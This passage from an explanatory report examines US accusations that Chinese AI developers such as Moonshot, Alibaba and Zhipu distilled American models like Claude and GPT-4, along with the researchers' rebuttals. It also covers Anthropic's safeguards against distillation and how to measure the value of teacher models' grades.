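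The two sides disagree about how much the Chinese models depend on distilling American ones. In *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责* (冯, 2026), the computer scientist Bo An of Nanyang Technological University argues that the public evidence does not support calling distillation central, and points to efficient designs that the companies developed themselves. A similar argument followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) replied that there was no evidence for such claims, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The September report added detail, but it too rests on records that only Anthropic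 can examine.

Chinese researchers have published some of their uses of American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers had two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, write training examples in foreign languages. They improved and graded the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Reuters also cites two people familiar with Chinese developers' work, who said distillation was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

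A better test would be what happens when less output from American models is available. Anthropic has added safeguards, including showing users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Zhipu had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to more effective safeguards against distillation.

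If that account is right, the teachers' output was useful to Zhipu. But the delay does not show how much of that value came from Claude's grades and how much from its written answers. New US limits on computing power also threaten to delay the release further. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it describes no comparison with human feedback. Measuring what the grades contributed would require training the same student twice, once on Claude's grades and once on grades that people gave to the same answers using the same rubric.
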